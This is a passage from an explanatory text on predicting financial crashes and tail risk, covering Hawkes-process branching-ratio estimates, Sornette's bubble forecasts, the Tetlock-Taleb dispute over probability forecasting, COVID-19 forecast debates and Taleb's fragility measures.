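| Branching ratio *n* | Average total per outside event | Share of events triggered by earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

The share in the last column equals *n* because only one event in each average total of 1/(1 − *n*) comes from outside. An estimate of *n* is therefore an estimate of the share of activity that the market generates itself. When *n* is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the average total, which is five times as large at 0.99 as at 0.95.

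Even with a high branching ratio *n*, most outside events have small effects. If the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption, 39 percent of them trigger nothing when *n* is 0.95. At the critical value of 1, cascade sizes have a fat tail with an exponent α of 0.5, so their mean is infinite, although most cascades are still small (Bouchaud, 2024, *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*). Below 1, cascades become exponentially rare beyond a size proportional to 1/(1 − *n*)². Raising *n* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that size a hundred times larger. Above 1, a cascade has some chance of never stopping.

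### The dispute over the branching ratio

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a Hawkes process to about 24 million price changes in E-mini futures between January 1998 and August 2010. Their estimates of *n*, made separately in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, were about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and were between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. By this measure, the share of price changes due to outside information fell from 70 percent in 1998 to under 30 percent from 2007. They attributed the rise in *n* mainly to automated trading. Busier markets alone did not explain the rise, because the estimates were much lower when they kept the number of price changes each day but randomized their timing.

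On 27 April 2010, when a credit rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt, prices fell by an amount similar to the fall in the flash crash of 6 May, and trading volume was also similar. The branching ratio stayed within its normal range on 27 April, but on 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the height of the crash. It was already abnormally high by 2:30, about a quarter of an hour before the worst of the fall.

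This result was promising, but Filimonov and Sornette knew when the crash had happened before they looked for a warning. Their threshold for an abnormal reading was a level that *n* normally exceeds 5 percent of the time. With a new reading every five minutes, that threshold would produce about four false alarms in an ordinary trading day.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the rise in *n*. They worked at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management and studied the same futures from 1998 to 2011. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the influence of a price change fades exponentially and used windows too short to capture slow reactions. Hardiman and colleagues allowed for influence that fades much more slowly, fitted the model to two months of data at a time, and found *n* close to 1 throughout the period.

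To explain the difference, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets in which the branching ratio, *n*, was always exactly 1 but traders reacted faster each year. When they applied the earlier method to 30-minute windows of this artificial data, it wrongly showed *n* well below 1 and rising steadily, because more reactions fell inside the window as they sped up. The team therefore agreed that short-term feedback had increased, but not that total feedback had.

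In reply, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) argued in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that long windows create an error in the opposite direction. They simulated events with no feedback, changing only the rate of outside events from time to time. The fitted branching ratio was close to 1, although the true value was 0.

A simpler estimator shows how this can happen. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, count the events in many equal stretches of time and calculate:

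*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the counts)

If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the variance equals the mean and the estimate is 0. Feedback bunches events together, which raises the variance. But changes in the flow of news also raise the variance. Suppose news alone causes an average of 50 price changes per hour on quiet days and 150 on equally common busy days. The overall mean is 100 and the variance is 2,600, so the formula gives 0.80 for a market with no feedback.

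Hardiman and Bouchaud reproduced the rise in *n* when they used a fixed 30-second counting period. The rise disappeared when they halved the period every 18 months to keep pace with faster trading. They warned, however, that their conclusion holds only if markets behave like a Hawkes process.

Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, let the rate of outside events vary and found that *n* was usually well below 1. Assuming a constant rate raised the estimate by as much as 0.3 when windows covered several days. Letting the rate vary freely may make the estimate too low, though, because the model can count slow feedback as outside events.

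Both groups find that in recent years, most price changes follow from earlier ones, but the model does not show why one change follows another. If a fund splits a large order into a hundred small ones, its later trades can look like reactions to the first, even though nobody reacted to it. The model used in 2012 also gives every price change the same weight, regardless of size. A high branching ratio therefore does not show that a crash is near.

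### Matching price jumps to the news

Another approach is to check whether large price moves coincided with news. Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Riding Wavelets*, did this for about 300 American stocks from 2015 to 2022. They counted a jump when a one-minute price change was more than four times the stock's usual variation at that time of day. Only about 4.3 percent of the 37,452 jumps occurred within three minutes of a news item in their databases.

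This figure almost certainly understates the role of news. The study covered only the hours from 10:30 to 15:00, partly to avoid reactions to overnight news, and left out days with Federal Reserve announcements. The news databases also missed some important events. The largest joint jump in the data came at 14:13 on 24 September 2019, when 248 stocks jumped within a minute. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, but the news labels did not include the announcement.

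Researchers can use the pattern of trading around a price jump to judge whether news or feedback caused it, without relying on a news database. After unexpected news, trading typically goes from calm to frantic at once and then settles down. When feedback causes the jump, activity tends to build up beforehand and die away at a similar pace. Riccardo Marcaccioli and colleagues used this difference in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021). But their method worked only when activity closely followed a particular curve, which it did for about 5,000 of some 37,000 jumps.

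Aubrun and colleagues replaced the curve with wavelets, short wave-shaped functions that measure how a signal varies over different lengths of time. They described the hour before and the hour after each jump with 42 numbers and looked for the combinations that varied most across the data. The most important combination was the difference between activity before and after the jump. Using it, they also found an unexpected group of jumps in which nearly all the unusual activity came beforehand. They suggest that these jumps came from feedback that stopped quickly, or from scheduled announcements that turned out to be dull.

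About half of all jumps had more activity afterwards, which would normally point to an outside cause. News thus appears to cause 4.3 percent of jumps by one method and about 50 percent by the other. Aubrun and colleagues think the gap exists partly because stocks react to one another. If one company's shares jump for no clear reason, traders in similar companies may treat the jump as news.

The evidence for such contagion is mixed. The number of stocks that jump together has a fat tail with an α of about 1, up to roughly 100 stocks, which is close to what a branching process near its critical point would produce. Many large joint jumps also included at least one stock whose activity had built up beforehand, as if it had set off the others. However, the classification of each stock is uncertain, and a larger group is more likely to contain a misclassified one. Data from within the minute could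 show which stock moved first.

### Why Sornette expects warning signs

Didier Sornette argues that the largest crashes are dragon-kings, which arise from a separate mechanism that makes them partly predictable. One of his arguments is based on drawdowns, the total losses from a peak to the next low. If the market fell 10 percent in a day about once in 1,000 trading days, and each day were independent, three such days in a row would happen about once in four million years. Runs of losses on that scale have occurred within a single century, so the days cannot be independent.

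That reasoning rules out independence, but it does not show that the largest crashes belong to a separate class, because ordinary feedback also makes turbulent days cluster. Bouchaud describes a sandpile model that produces both ordinary avalanches and a separate class of landslides. As sand is added, the slope steepens and each rolling grain dislodges more of the others. The sizes of most avalanches follow a power law, but once each rolling grain dislodges more than one other on average (a branching ratio above 1), a landslide can flatten the whole pile. These landslides form a separate hump at the far end of a graph of avalanche sizes. Real markets have had too few great crashes for such a hump to be easy to see.

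Sornette's model of bubbles starts from growth that is faster than exponential. A price that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals. Suppose instead that rising prices attract buyers so strongly that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6 and the next 3. The intervals add up to 24 months, so this growth cannot continue beyond that point. The model calls this limit the critical time, *t*c. The version that Sornette and his colleagues fit to prices is:

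ln *p*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*t*c − *t*)^*m* + *C*(*t*c − *t*)^*m* cos(ω ln(*t*c − *t*) − φ)

Here *p* is the price, *B* is negative and *m* lies between 0 and 1, so the price stays finite but its growth rate rises without limit as *t*c approaches. The cosine term adds swings that speed up, with peaks perhaps 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before *t*c. Fitting the curve to past prices gives an estimate of *t*c.

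In the theory behind the formula, *t*c is the most likely time for the bubble to end, but a crash can come earlier or not at all. Investors who know this may still hold the asset, because its price rises fast enough to compensate them for the growing risk. If they knew the date for certain, they would sell before it and bring the crash forward.

### How well the forecasts have done

Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou made their best-known successful forecast in June 2005. They found faster-than-exponential growth in house prices in 22 American states and expected a turning point around the middle of 2006. National house prices peaked at about that time. In July 2009 Sornette's group predicted that a bubble in Shanghai shares would most likely burst between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August and fell by more than 20 percent that month.

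Other forecasts failed. In 2002 Sornette and Zhou applied a related model to falling American share prices. They predicted a rally until about early 2003, followed by a severe decline lasting into 2004. The S&P 500 instead rose by about a quarter in 2003.

To make such forecasts easier to check, Sornette's group started the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009. The group wrote its forecasts in a document and at first published only the document's digital fingerprint, a code that would change if anyone altered the text, so it could not revise the forecasts unnoticed. It released the document months later, so the forecasts could not influence the market before then.

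Scoring the forecasts was harder. A bubble in this model can end in a crash, a slow decline or a plateau, so someone has to decide what counts as a success. The results also have to be compared with chance. If one period in five contains a market fall large enough to count, four random forecasts have a 59 percent chance of at least one success.

Critics have also questioned the model's fit. The economist James Feigenbaum reported in 2001 that the accelerating swings before the 1987 crash were not statistically significant without the last year of data. A forecaster would have needed to detect them before that year to give much warning. In 2013 David Brée and Nathan Joseph examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had fitted curves within the ranges that Sornette and a colleague had specified. They did find that the model could have predicted the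 2008 fall.

Sornette (2025) restates the case in *Mastering Uncertainty* but is more cautious about timing. He writes that prediction should resemble a medical diagnosis, in which a doctor recognises dangerous symptoms without knowing when the patient will fall ill. He says that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all had distinct precursors, including accelerating growth and assets that increasingly moved together. As evidence that the method works, he cites his group's warnings about American housing and Chinese shares.

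A doctor needs to know how often healthy people have the same symptoms as sick people, but Sornette gives no comparable count of market warning signs that weren't followed by a crash. Suppose a crash begins in one month out of 100, and a warning sign appears before 80 percent of crashes but also in 10 percent of quiet months. In 1,000 months, the sign would appear before 8 of the 10 crashes and raise 99 false alarms. Investors who sold at every alarm would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

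### Warnings without dates

Sornette also relies on a more general theory of early-warning signals, which applies to ecosystems as well as markets. Bouchaud illustrates it with a quantity that random shocks push away from its normal level while a force of strength κ pulls it back. Its recovery time is proportional to 1/κ, and its variance is σ²/(2κ), where σ measures the size of the shocks. If the force weakens by half, both double. Slow recovery is the more reliable signal, because larger shocks alone can raise the variance.

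Neither signal shows when a crash will come, because the force may keep weakening, stay weak for years or recover. Markets also do not always show the expected signs. Sornette says that fluctuations grow as a system approaches a transition, but also that volatility was often stable or falling before the great crashes. If both are right, volatility is not a reliable way to tell whether a crash is coming.

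Shiller similarly thought in 1988 that widespread fear of a crash might help predict how volatile a market would be, but not the day of the crash or the size of the largest fall. The best warning of the October 1987 crash was of this kind. A week earlier, on 12 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

Knowing how a crash could happen can be useful even without knowing when. The five-second trading pause in May 2010 did not depend on anyone having predicted the crash. A broker can also refuse to run an algorithm that sells regardless of price. After the 1987 crash, the SEC pointed out that other investors had been unable to gauge how much portfolio insurers would need to sell under their models. Regulators could have estimated that amount beforehand from the size of the insured portfolios, without knowing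 when prices would fall.

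## Judging what a probability forecast says about extremes

Nobody can yet reliably predict when a crash will happen, but many people estimate the probability of one within the year. Over the past fifteen years, psychologists have tested such estimates and found ways to improve them. Taleb objects that even an accurate probability leaves out how large the event will be. He argues that when the distribution has a fat tail, the size is most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

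### How the forecasting tournaments worked

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 and paid five university teams to compete. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how thousands of volunteers gave numerical probabilities for more than 500 events. One question, from September 2011, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

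Each question had to pass what Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will Syria become unstable?" fails, but "Will Bashar al-Assad leave office by 31 December?" passes.

IARPA graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Some versions add the squared difference for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question but does not change how forecasters rank.

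Untrained volunteers working alone averaged scores of 0.189, and trained teams averaged 0.136. The "superforecasters", the top 2 percent each year, worked together in elite teams and averaged 0.093. They stayed accurate across hundreds of new questions, whereas scores due to luck should have slipped back towards the average in the following year. The project also combined individual forecasts and usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1, because if several people who know different things each say 75 percent, their combined evidence usually justifies a higher figure.

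Mellers and colleagues report that these methods made amateurs 30 percent more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the project's Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its competitors.

All these gains came from questions of middling difficulty, because the organizers chose events that experts thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance. A question about whether 100 million people would die in a nuclear war tomorrow would have been useless, because nearly everyone would have answered it correctly.

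The Brier score also barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. If the true probability is *p*, a forecast of *f* has an average penalty (*f* − *p*)² higher than that of the best possible forecast. Forecasting 50 percent when the true probability is 60 percent adds 0.01 to the penalty. Forecasting zero when it is one in a thousand adds 0.000001, one ten-thousandth as much, although the forecaster has called a real danger impossible. Tetlock acknowledges that the Brier score is lenient on extreme overconfidence. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

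Adding more events to a test of rare-event forecasts makes it more reliable, but only slowly. If 100 independent events each have a 2 percent chance of happening, there is a 13 percent chance that none will happen, and a forecaster who gave them all zero probability would then get a perfect score.

### A probability without a size

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the size of the event. A bet that pays $100 if the stock market falls by a fifth is a binary, while a pension fund's exposure to the same fall is vanilla because its loss grows as the market drops further. They agreed that most real exposures are vanilla and that binaries capture them poorly.

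Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up but bets on it going down. His bet is consistent with his forecast if, for example, the market has a 70 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling 10 percent. The market will then probably rise, but its average move is a fall of 2.3 percent.

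In Taleb's formal version, P_K is the exceedance probability, the chance that a loss passes some threshold *K*. The decision depends on the tail expectation G_K, the probability-weighted size of all losses beyond *K*:

G_K = *K* × P_K + ∫ P_x d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

The first term treats every loss beyond the threshold as if it were exactly *K*. The integral adds the excess, counting each further dollar by the probability that the loss reaches it. For a Pareto tail with exponent α above 1, the integral equals *K* × P_K / (α − 1), so the total is:

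G_K = *K* × P_K × α / (α − 1)

Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of losing more than $1 billion. Multiplying the two numbers gives $10 million, whatever the shape of the tail. The table shows the tail expectation, first with no limit on the loss and then with losses capped at $10 billion.

| α | Tail expectation, no limit | Tail expectation, losses capped at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 million | $15 million |
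| 1.5 | $30 million | $24 million |
| 1.1 | $110 million | $31 million |
| 1 | Infinite | $33 million |
| 0.7 | Infinite | $43 million |

With a thin tail, the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it is close to the tail expectation. Taleb calculates that for a bell curve and a threshold with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded, the tail expectation is only about 15 percent higher than this product, and the gap shrinks as the threshold rises. With a Pareto tail, the ratio between the two stays the same however high the threshold is.

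The probability and the tail expectation can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a log-normal distribution whose average stays fixed while its spread increases. If the spread parameter σ rises from 1 to 3, the chance of an above-average result drops from 31 to 7 percent, but the share of the average that comes from such results rises from 69 to 93 percent. Similarly, a riskier venture capital project may be less likely to succeed but worth far more if it does.

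Taleb also describes a simplified investment that earns 1 − *x*² each day, where *x* is the size of that day's market move. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the investment gains 2. In another week the market doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5, and the investment loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so an investor who predicted an average below 1 would be right both times but still lose heavily in the second week.

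### When a better probability still helps

The tail expectation is the exceedance probability multiplied by the average size of the losses beyond the threshold. If α is known, doubling P_K doubles the tail expectation. For example, if α = 1.5 and a forecaster correctly raises the company's chance of a billion-dollar loss from 1 to 2 percent, the estimated tail expectation rises from $30 million to $60 million. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) go too far in *The Probability Conflation* when they write that skill at predicting P_K "provides no information on" G_K. They would be right if whatever changed the probability also changed the likely size of the loss by an unknown amount, as in the log-normal example.

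But α is usually not known well. If it could equally well be 1.1 or 1.5, the simple product must be multiplied by either 11 or 3, a bigger difference than that between 1 and 2 percent. The average of these two multipliers is 7, while the multiplier for the average α of 1.3 is only 4.3. An analyst who uses only a middle value of α will therefore underestimate the risk.

Forecasters could try to supply α by giving probabilities for two thresholds. If they give a 1 percent chance of losing more than $1 billion and a 0.03 percent chance of losing more than $10 billion, α is about 1.5 and the tail expectation is $29 million. If they raise the second figure to 0.08 percent, α is about 1.1 and the tail expectation is $113 million. No tournament could show which figure was right, because even at 0.08 percent, a loss that large would occur less than once in a thousand forecasts.

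The shape of the tail therefore has to come mostly from historical data, and Taleb is right that extreme value theory is the proper tool. But there may not be enough historical data either. For the epidemics, α could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7 based on the historical record.

Capping the loss greatly reduces the effect of α. As α falls from 1.5 to 0.7, the company's capped tail expectation rises only from $24 million to $43 million. A forecast that correctly moves the probability from 1 to 2 percent then matters about as much as that whole range of α. Taleb similarly writes that risk management is about changing the payoff "rather than making 'good forecasts'".

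But the cap must be fairly close to the threshold. The world's population caps pandemic deaths, but that cap is thousands of times a threshold of a million deaths. With that cap, the multiplier is about 3 if α is 1.5 and about 77 if α is 0.62, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate.

### The quarrel over COVID-19 forecasts

In 2020 the *International Journal of Forecasting* invited Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis to debate forecasts of the pandemic. Both thought forecasting had failed. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb thought it wrong to base decisions on single-number forecasts.

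*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists predictions that were far too high. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. During the swine flu outbreak, modellers predicted 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, where the disease eventually killed 457.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that the critics were as wrong as the forecasters. They show a log-normal distribution in which 85 percent of outcomes fall below the average. A correct forecast of that average would usually be higher than the outcome, so a list of overestimates does not prove that the forecasters misjudged the risk. But the same argument could excuse any series of exaggerated forecasts, and it is a weak defence of the Georgia model, which predicted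 deaths in one state over one month.

Ioannidis and colleagues answered that serious modellers never summarize a skewed distribution with a single number. Many COVID-19 modellers published ranges, but these were often too narrow. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. When cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95 percent of them.

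*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models failed to beat the simple assumption that case numbers would stay the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the debate in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) and concluded that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

The two sides also disagreed about the 72 epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb had used to estimate the tail. Ioannidis and colleagues called the list badly biased because it contains only the most noticed outbreaks. Its first epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa, for example, dates from 1920. They argued that the tail would look less heavy if the list included the many smaller outbreaks that nobody recorded.

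Adding small outbreaks would lower the share of outbreaks that become enormous, but it would not change the number of enormous epidemics per century or α, which depends only on how the large outbreaks compare with one another. Missing large epidemics would be a more serious problem. Taleb and colleagues addressed this by drawing random groups of 30 epidemics from the list, and they found similar values of α each time. This shows that the estimate does not depend on a few entries, but it does not show whether large epidemics are missing from the list.

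Ioannidis and colleagues accepted that extreme forecasts can justify immediate precautions while little is known about a new disease, but they thought better data should then replace those forecasts. Taleb and colleagues denied that the tail gets thinner as knowledge grows. They are right about pandemics in general, but data on a particular virus can rule out some of the worst outcomes. If a virus kills 1 percent of the people it infects, it cannot kill more than about 78 million in a world of 7.8 billion, unless it mutates.

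Forecasts of a pandemic are also hard to grade because people react to them. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, said cases could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues regard this as a warning about what would happen if nobody acted, and say it should not be judged for accuracy as a forecast would be. Tetlock proposes asking conditional questions, such as how many people will fall ill if restaurants close and how many if they stay open. This is a clear improvement, but only the forecast for the chosen policy can be scored.

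The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to the World Health Organization estimate quoted in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. That total cannot show whether the distribution of epidemic deaths is fat-tailed, because both a fat-tailed and a thinner-tailed distribution can easily produce one epidemic of that size.

### Hits, false alarms and concessions

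In a footnote to their COVID-19 paper, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", objecting to the use of tournaments instead of extreme value theory to assess tails. Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that they had never tried to assess tails, and that they wanted to help analysts answer questions whose answers would soon be known.

They also pointed out that Taleb, in *The Black Swan*, had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments because their Brier scores showed that political experts forecast badly. That is a fair reply, because anyone who treats poor scores as good evidence that experts lack skill should treat strong scores on the same kind of question as good evidence of skill in other people.

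Tetlock and colleagues then used signal detection theory, which distinguishes a warning system's missed threats from its false alarms. The table gives their figures for two hypothetical groups whose skill levels roughly match those found in the tournaments.

| Real threats caught | False alarms from superforecasters | False alarms from ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
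| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Each false-alarm figure is the share of cases without a threat that were wrongly flagged. According to Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters try to reduce false alarms at every level of detection, and policymakers choose the level. They therefore consider their work complementary to Taleb's, since he mainly argues for a level at which hardly any systemic threat goes undetected.

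But their own figures give Taleb some support. Superforecasters halve the false alarms for someone content to catch half of the threats, but only reduce the false-alarm rate from 96 to 90 percent for someone who has to catch 99 percent of them. The figures also apply to events with a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. If only one reported threat in a thousand is real, catching 84 percent of the real ones would mean about 600 false alarms for each threat caught, even with superforecasters.

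Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody knew how quickly it would fall, because nobody had tested superforecasters on tail risks.

Taleb has made concessions too. In his 2020 paper on binary forecasts, he accepts them for elections, for whether a patient will survive, and for whether a customer will buy a wedding ring. In the COVID-19 paper, he and his colleagues also acknowledge that some claims about risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues used this admission to argue that nobody can separate frivolous claims from serious ones without judging probabilities.

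Each side uses an example that favors its case. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent. Taleb and colleagues ask who would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15 to 17 percent. If the likely severity stays the same, the first change multiplies the expected harm by ten and the second raises it by 13 percent. Taleb's doubt about the second case is reasonable because hardly anyone knows the severity of a war to within 13 percent, but that doubt does not apply to a tenfold increase.

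In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues denied that the two approaches are complementary and said the 2013 paper with Tetlock had argued the opposite. They also presented a new result about inferring a size from a probability. For a Pareto tail with exponent α, the threshold exceeded with probability P_K is proportional to P_K^(−1/α). Halving the probability raises the threshold by 59 percent if α is 1.5, but quadruples it if α is 0.5. A small error in the probability can therefore produce a much larger error in the size.

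Taleb and colleagues prove that the average error can be infinite. This happens only if probabilities very close to zero remain plausible enough, which becomes less likely as evidence accumulates. They model the uncertain probability with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If they start from complete ignorance and set α to 0.62, the average threshold is infinite before anyone has seen such an event and becomes finite after one has been seen.

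They also overreach in concluding from an α below 1 that forecasts of tail events in war are "not compatible with probability theory". An α below 1 makes the average infinite, but the chance of passing a threshold is still well defined. Taleb and colleagues said in 2020 that this chance becomes easier to estimate as the average becomes harder to estimate.

### New evidence on rare events

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and related short-term developments, which brought superforecasters closer to the questions Taleb cares about. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved so far.

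The superforecasters' biggest misses were about artificial intelligence. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. It also did better on three other tests than most forecasters had expected. All four results depended on the same rapid progress, so the mistakes were not independent. The forecasters erred in the other direction on climate technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

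Individual superforecasters and experts did no better on average than a rule that always predicted no change. One reason was that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and such a rule scores very well until one does. Accuracy on the settled questions was also unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record does not yet show whose estimate of a distant catastrophe to trust more.

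Forecasting sizes instead of probabilities brings a different problem, because the forecasters' errors can have fat tails. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* documents this in 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, shows that the average of such estimates may never settle on a stable answer, and that adding experts can make it worse, because one expert's wild guess can outweigh everyone else's.

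Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they do not have this problem, which helps explain why averaging worked so well in the tournaments. Cooke recommends asking each expert for a full probability distribution and combining them. Larger and more diverse panels do improve accuracy when experts give distributions.

*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) proposes measures for scoring forecasts of rare events. In simulations, these measures ranked forecasting models consistently as the event's probability fell from 1 percent to one in a million, while the standard measures became unreliable. This partly supports Tetlock's hope that statisticians would find better tools, but scores of this kind still require some events to have happened, and they do not measure how large those events were.

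AI forecasters have improved quickly on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems had likely matched superforecasters on its benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

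Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that these questions are unlike the sparse-data problems its clients bring. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its examples support the objection. One question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices they were given.

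AI systems that learn from past patterns can have particular trouble predicting extremes when their training data contain hardly any examples. Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather* (2026) describes research in which AI weather models often missed or underestimated "gray swan" storms, such as tropical cyclones even rarer than those of category 5.

An AI system could quickly put probabilities on a million rare events, but people would have to wait for the events before they could score most of the forecasts. Researchers can avoid the wait when they can produce the events themselves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used up to 1,000 test questions to predict how often a language model would be prone to give particular harmful answers. A method based on extreme value theory had an average error of about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for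 a log-normal curve. The log-normal curve's moderate errors about the most extreme cases caused severe underestimates of how often the harmful behaviour would occur.

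## Acting when probabilities cannot be trusted

Someone who cannot estimate the chance of a disaster can often still estimate how much damage it would do, and reduce that damage in advance. Most of Taleb's practical advice follows from this idea. He tells people to notice where models are unreliable, identify positions that large shocks would harm disproportionately, limit what they can lose, and refuse any risk that could ruin them.

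### The fourth quadrant

In his 2008 essay, Taleb sorts decisions by whether the size of the outcome matters and whether the quantity has a fat tail.

| | Thin tail | Fat tail, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes or no matters | First quadrant: whether a patient is pregnant | Second quadrant: a fixed bet on whether a war starts |
| Size matters | Third quadrant: how much food a school needs | Fourth quadrant: how much an insurer pays after a hurricane |

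Taleb accepts using the best available model in the first three quadrants. In the fourth, he thinks people are better off with no model than with just any model. One reason is that the tail exponent α is hard to measure there. In more than 40,000 estimates from economic data, he found an average error of more than 1, and even a smaller error can multiply the expected losses beyond a threshold by more than ten.

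Unreliable probability estimates can also do harm, because people take more risk once they have a number, even one they know is unreliable. The wording of the estimate also affects how much risk they take. In experiments with the psychologist Dan Goldstein, Taleb found that people were more willing to risk a loss described as happening "once every thirty years" than one with a 3 percent chance each year, though the two risks are nearly the same.

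Taleb prefers to leave the fourth quadrant by "clipping tails", as an insurer does when it caps what it will pay for one hurricane. Where that is impossible, he recommends redundancy, or spare capacity that looks wasteful in normal times. Such capacity can be needed suddenly. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions.

Redundancy can be expensive. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year on $100 million of assets. If its owners put up $10 million and borrow the rest, they earn 10 percent on their money, but a 10 percent fall in asset values wipes out their investment. If they put up $30 million, the bank can survive a fall of almost 30 percent, but they earn only about 3 percent, plus whatever they save in interest. Managers who can keep past bonuses after a failure therefore have a reason to borrow more.

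The rule also doesn't specify how much redundancy is enough. Taleb asks whether 29 times the normal volume would have brought the system down, but he has no answer. Deciding which quadrant applies can be just as hard, since even data on 72 epidemics were not enough to determine the shape of the distribution's tail. Taleb treats unknown tails as fat, which is prudent but puts many economic decisions in the fourth quadrant.

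### Doubling the shock

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, call something fragile if greater variability in its surroundings makes its worst losses larger. They measure how much the tail expectation of losses grows as the spread of bad outcomes grows. They show that this fragility comes from harm that rises faster than the shock causing it, as when a coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in one big fall.

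A simple test for fragility is to double the shock and see whether the harm more than doubles. Suppose a fund loses $10 million if the market falls 10 percent, but $35 million if the market falls 20 percent, because lenders then force the fund to sell at low prices. The fund is fragile because the loss is 3.5 times as large when the shock is only twice as large.

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), turn the test into a formula:

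H = [f(*x* − Δ) + f(*x* + Δ)] / 2 − f(*x*)

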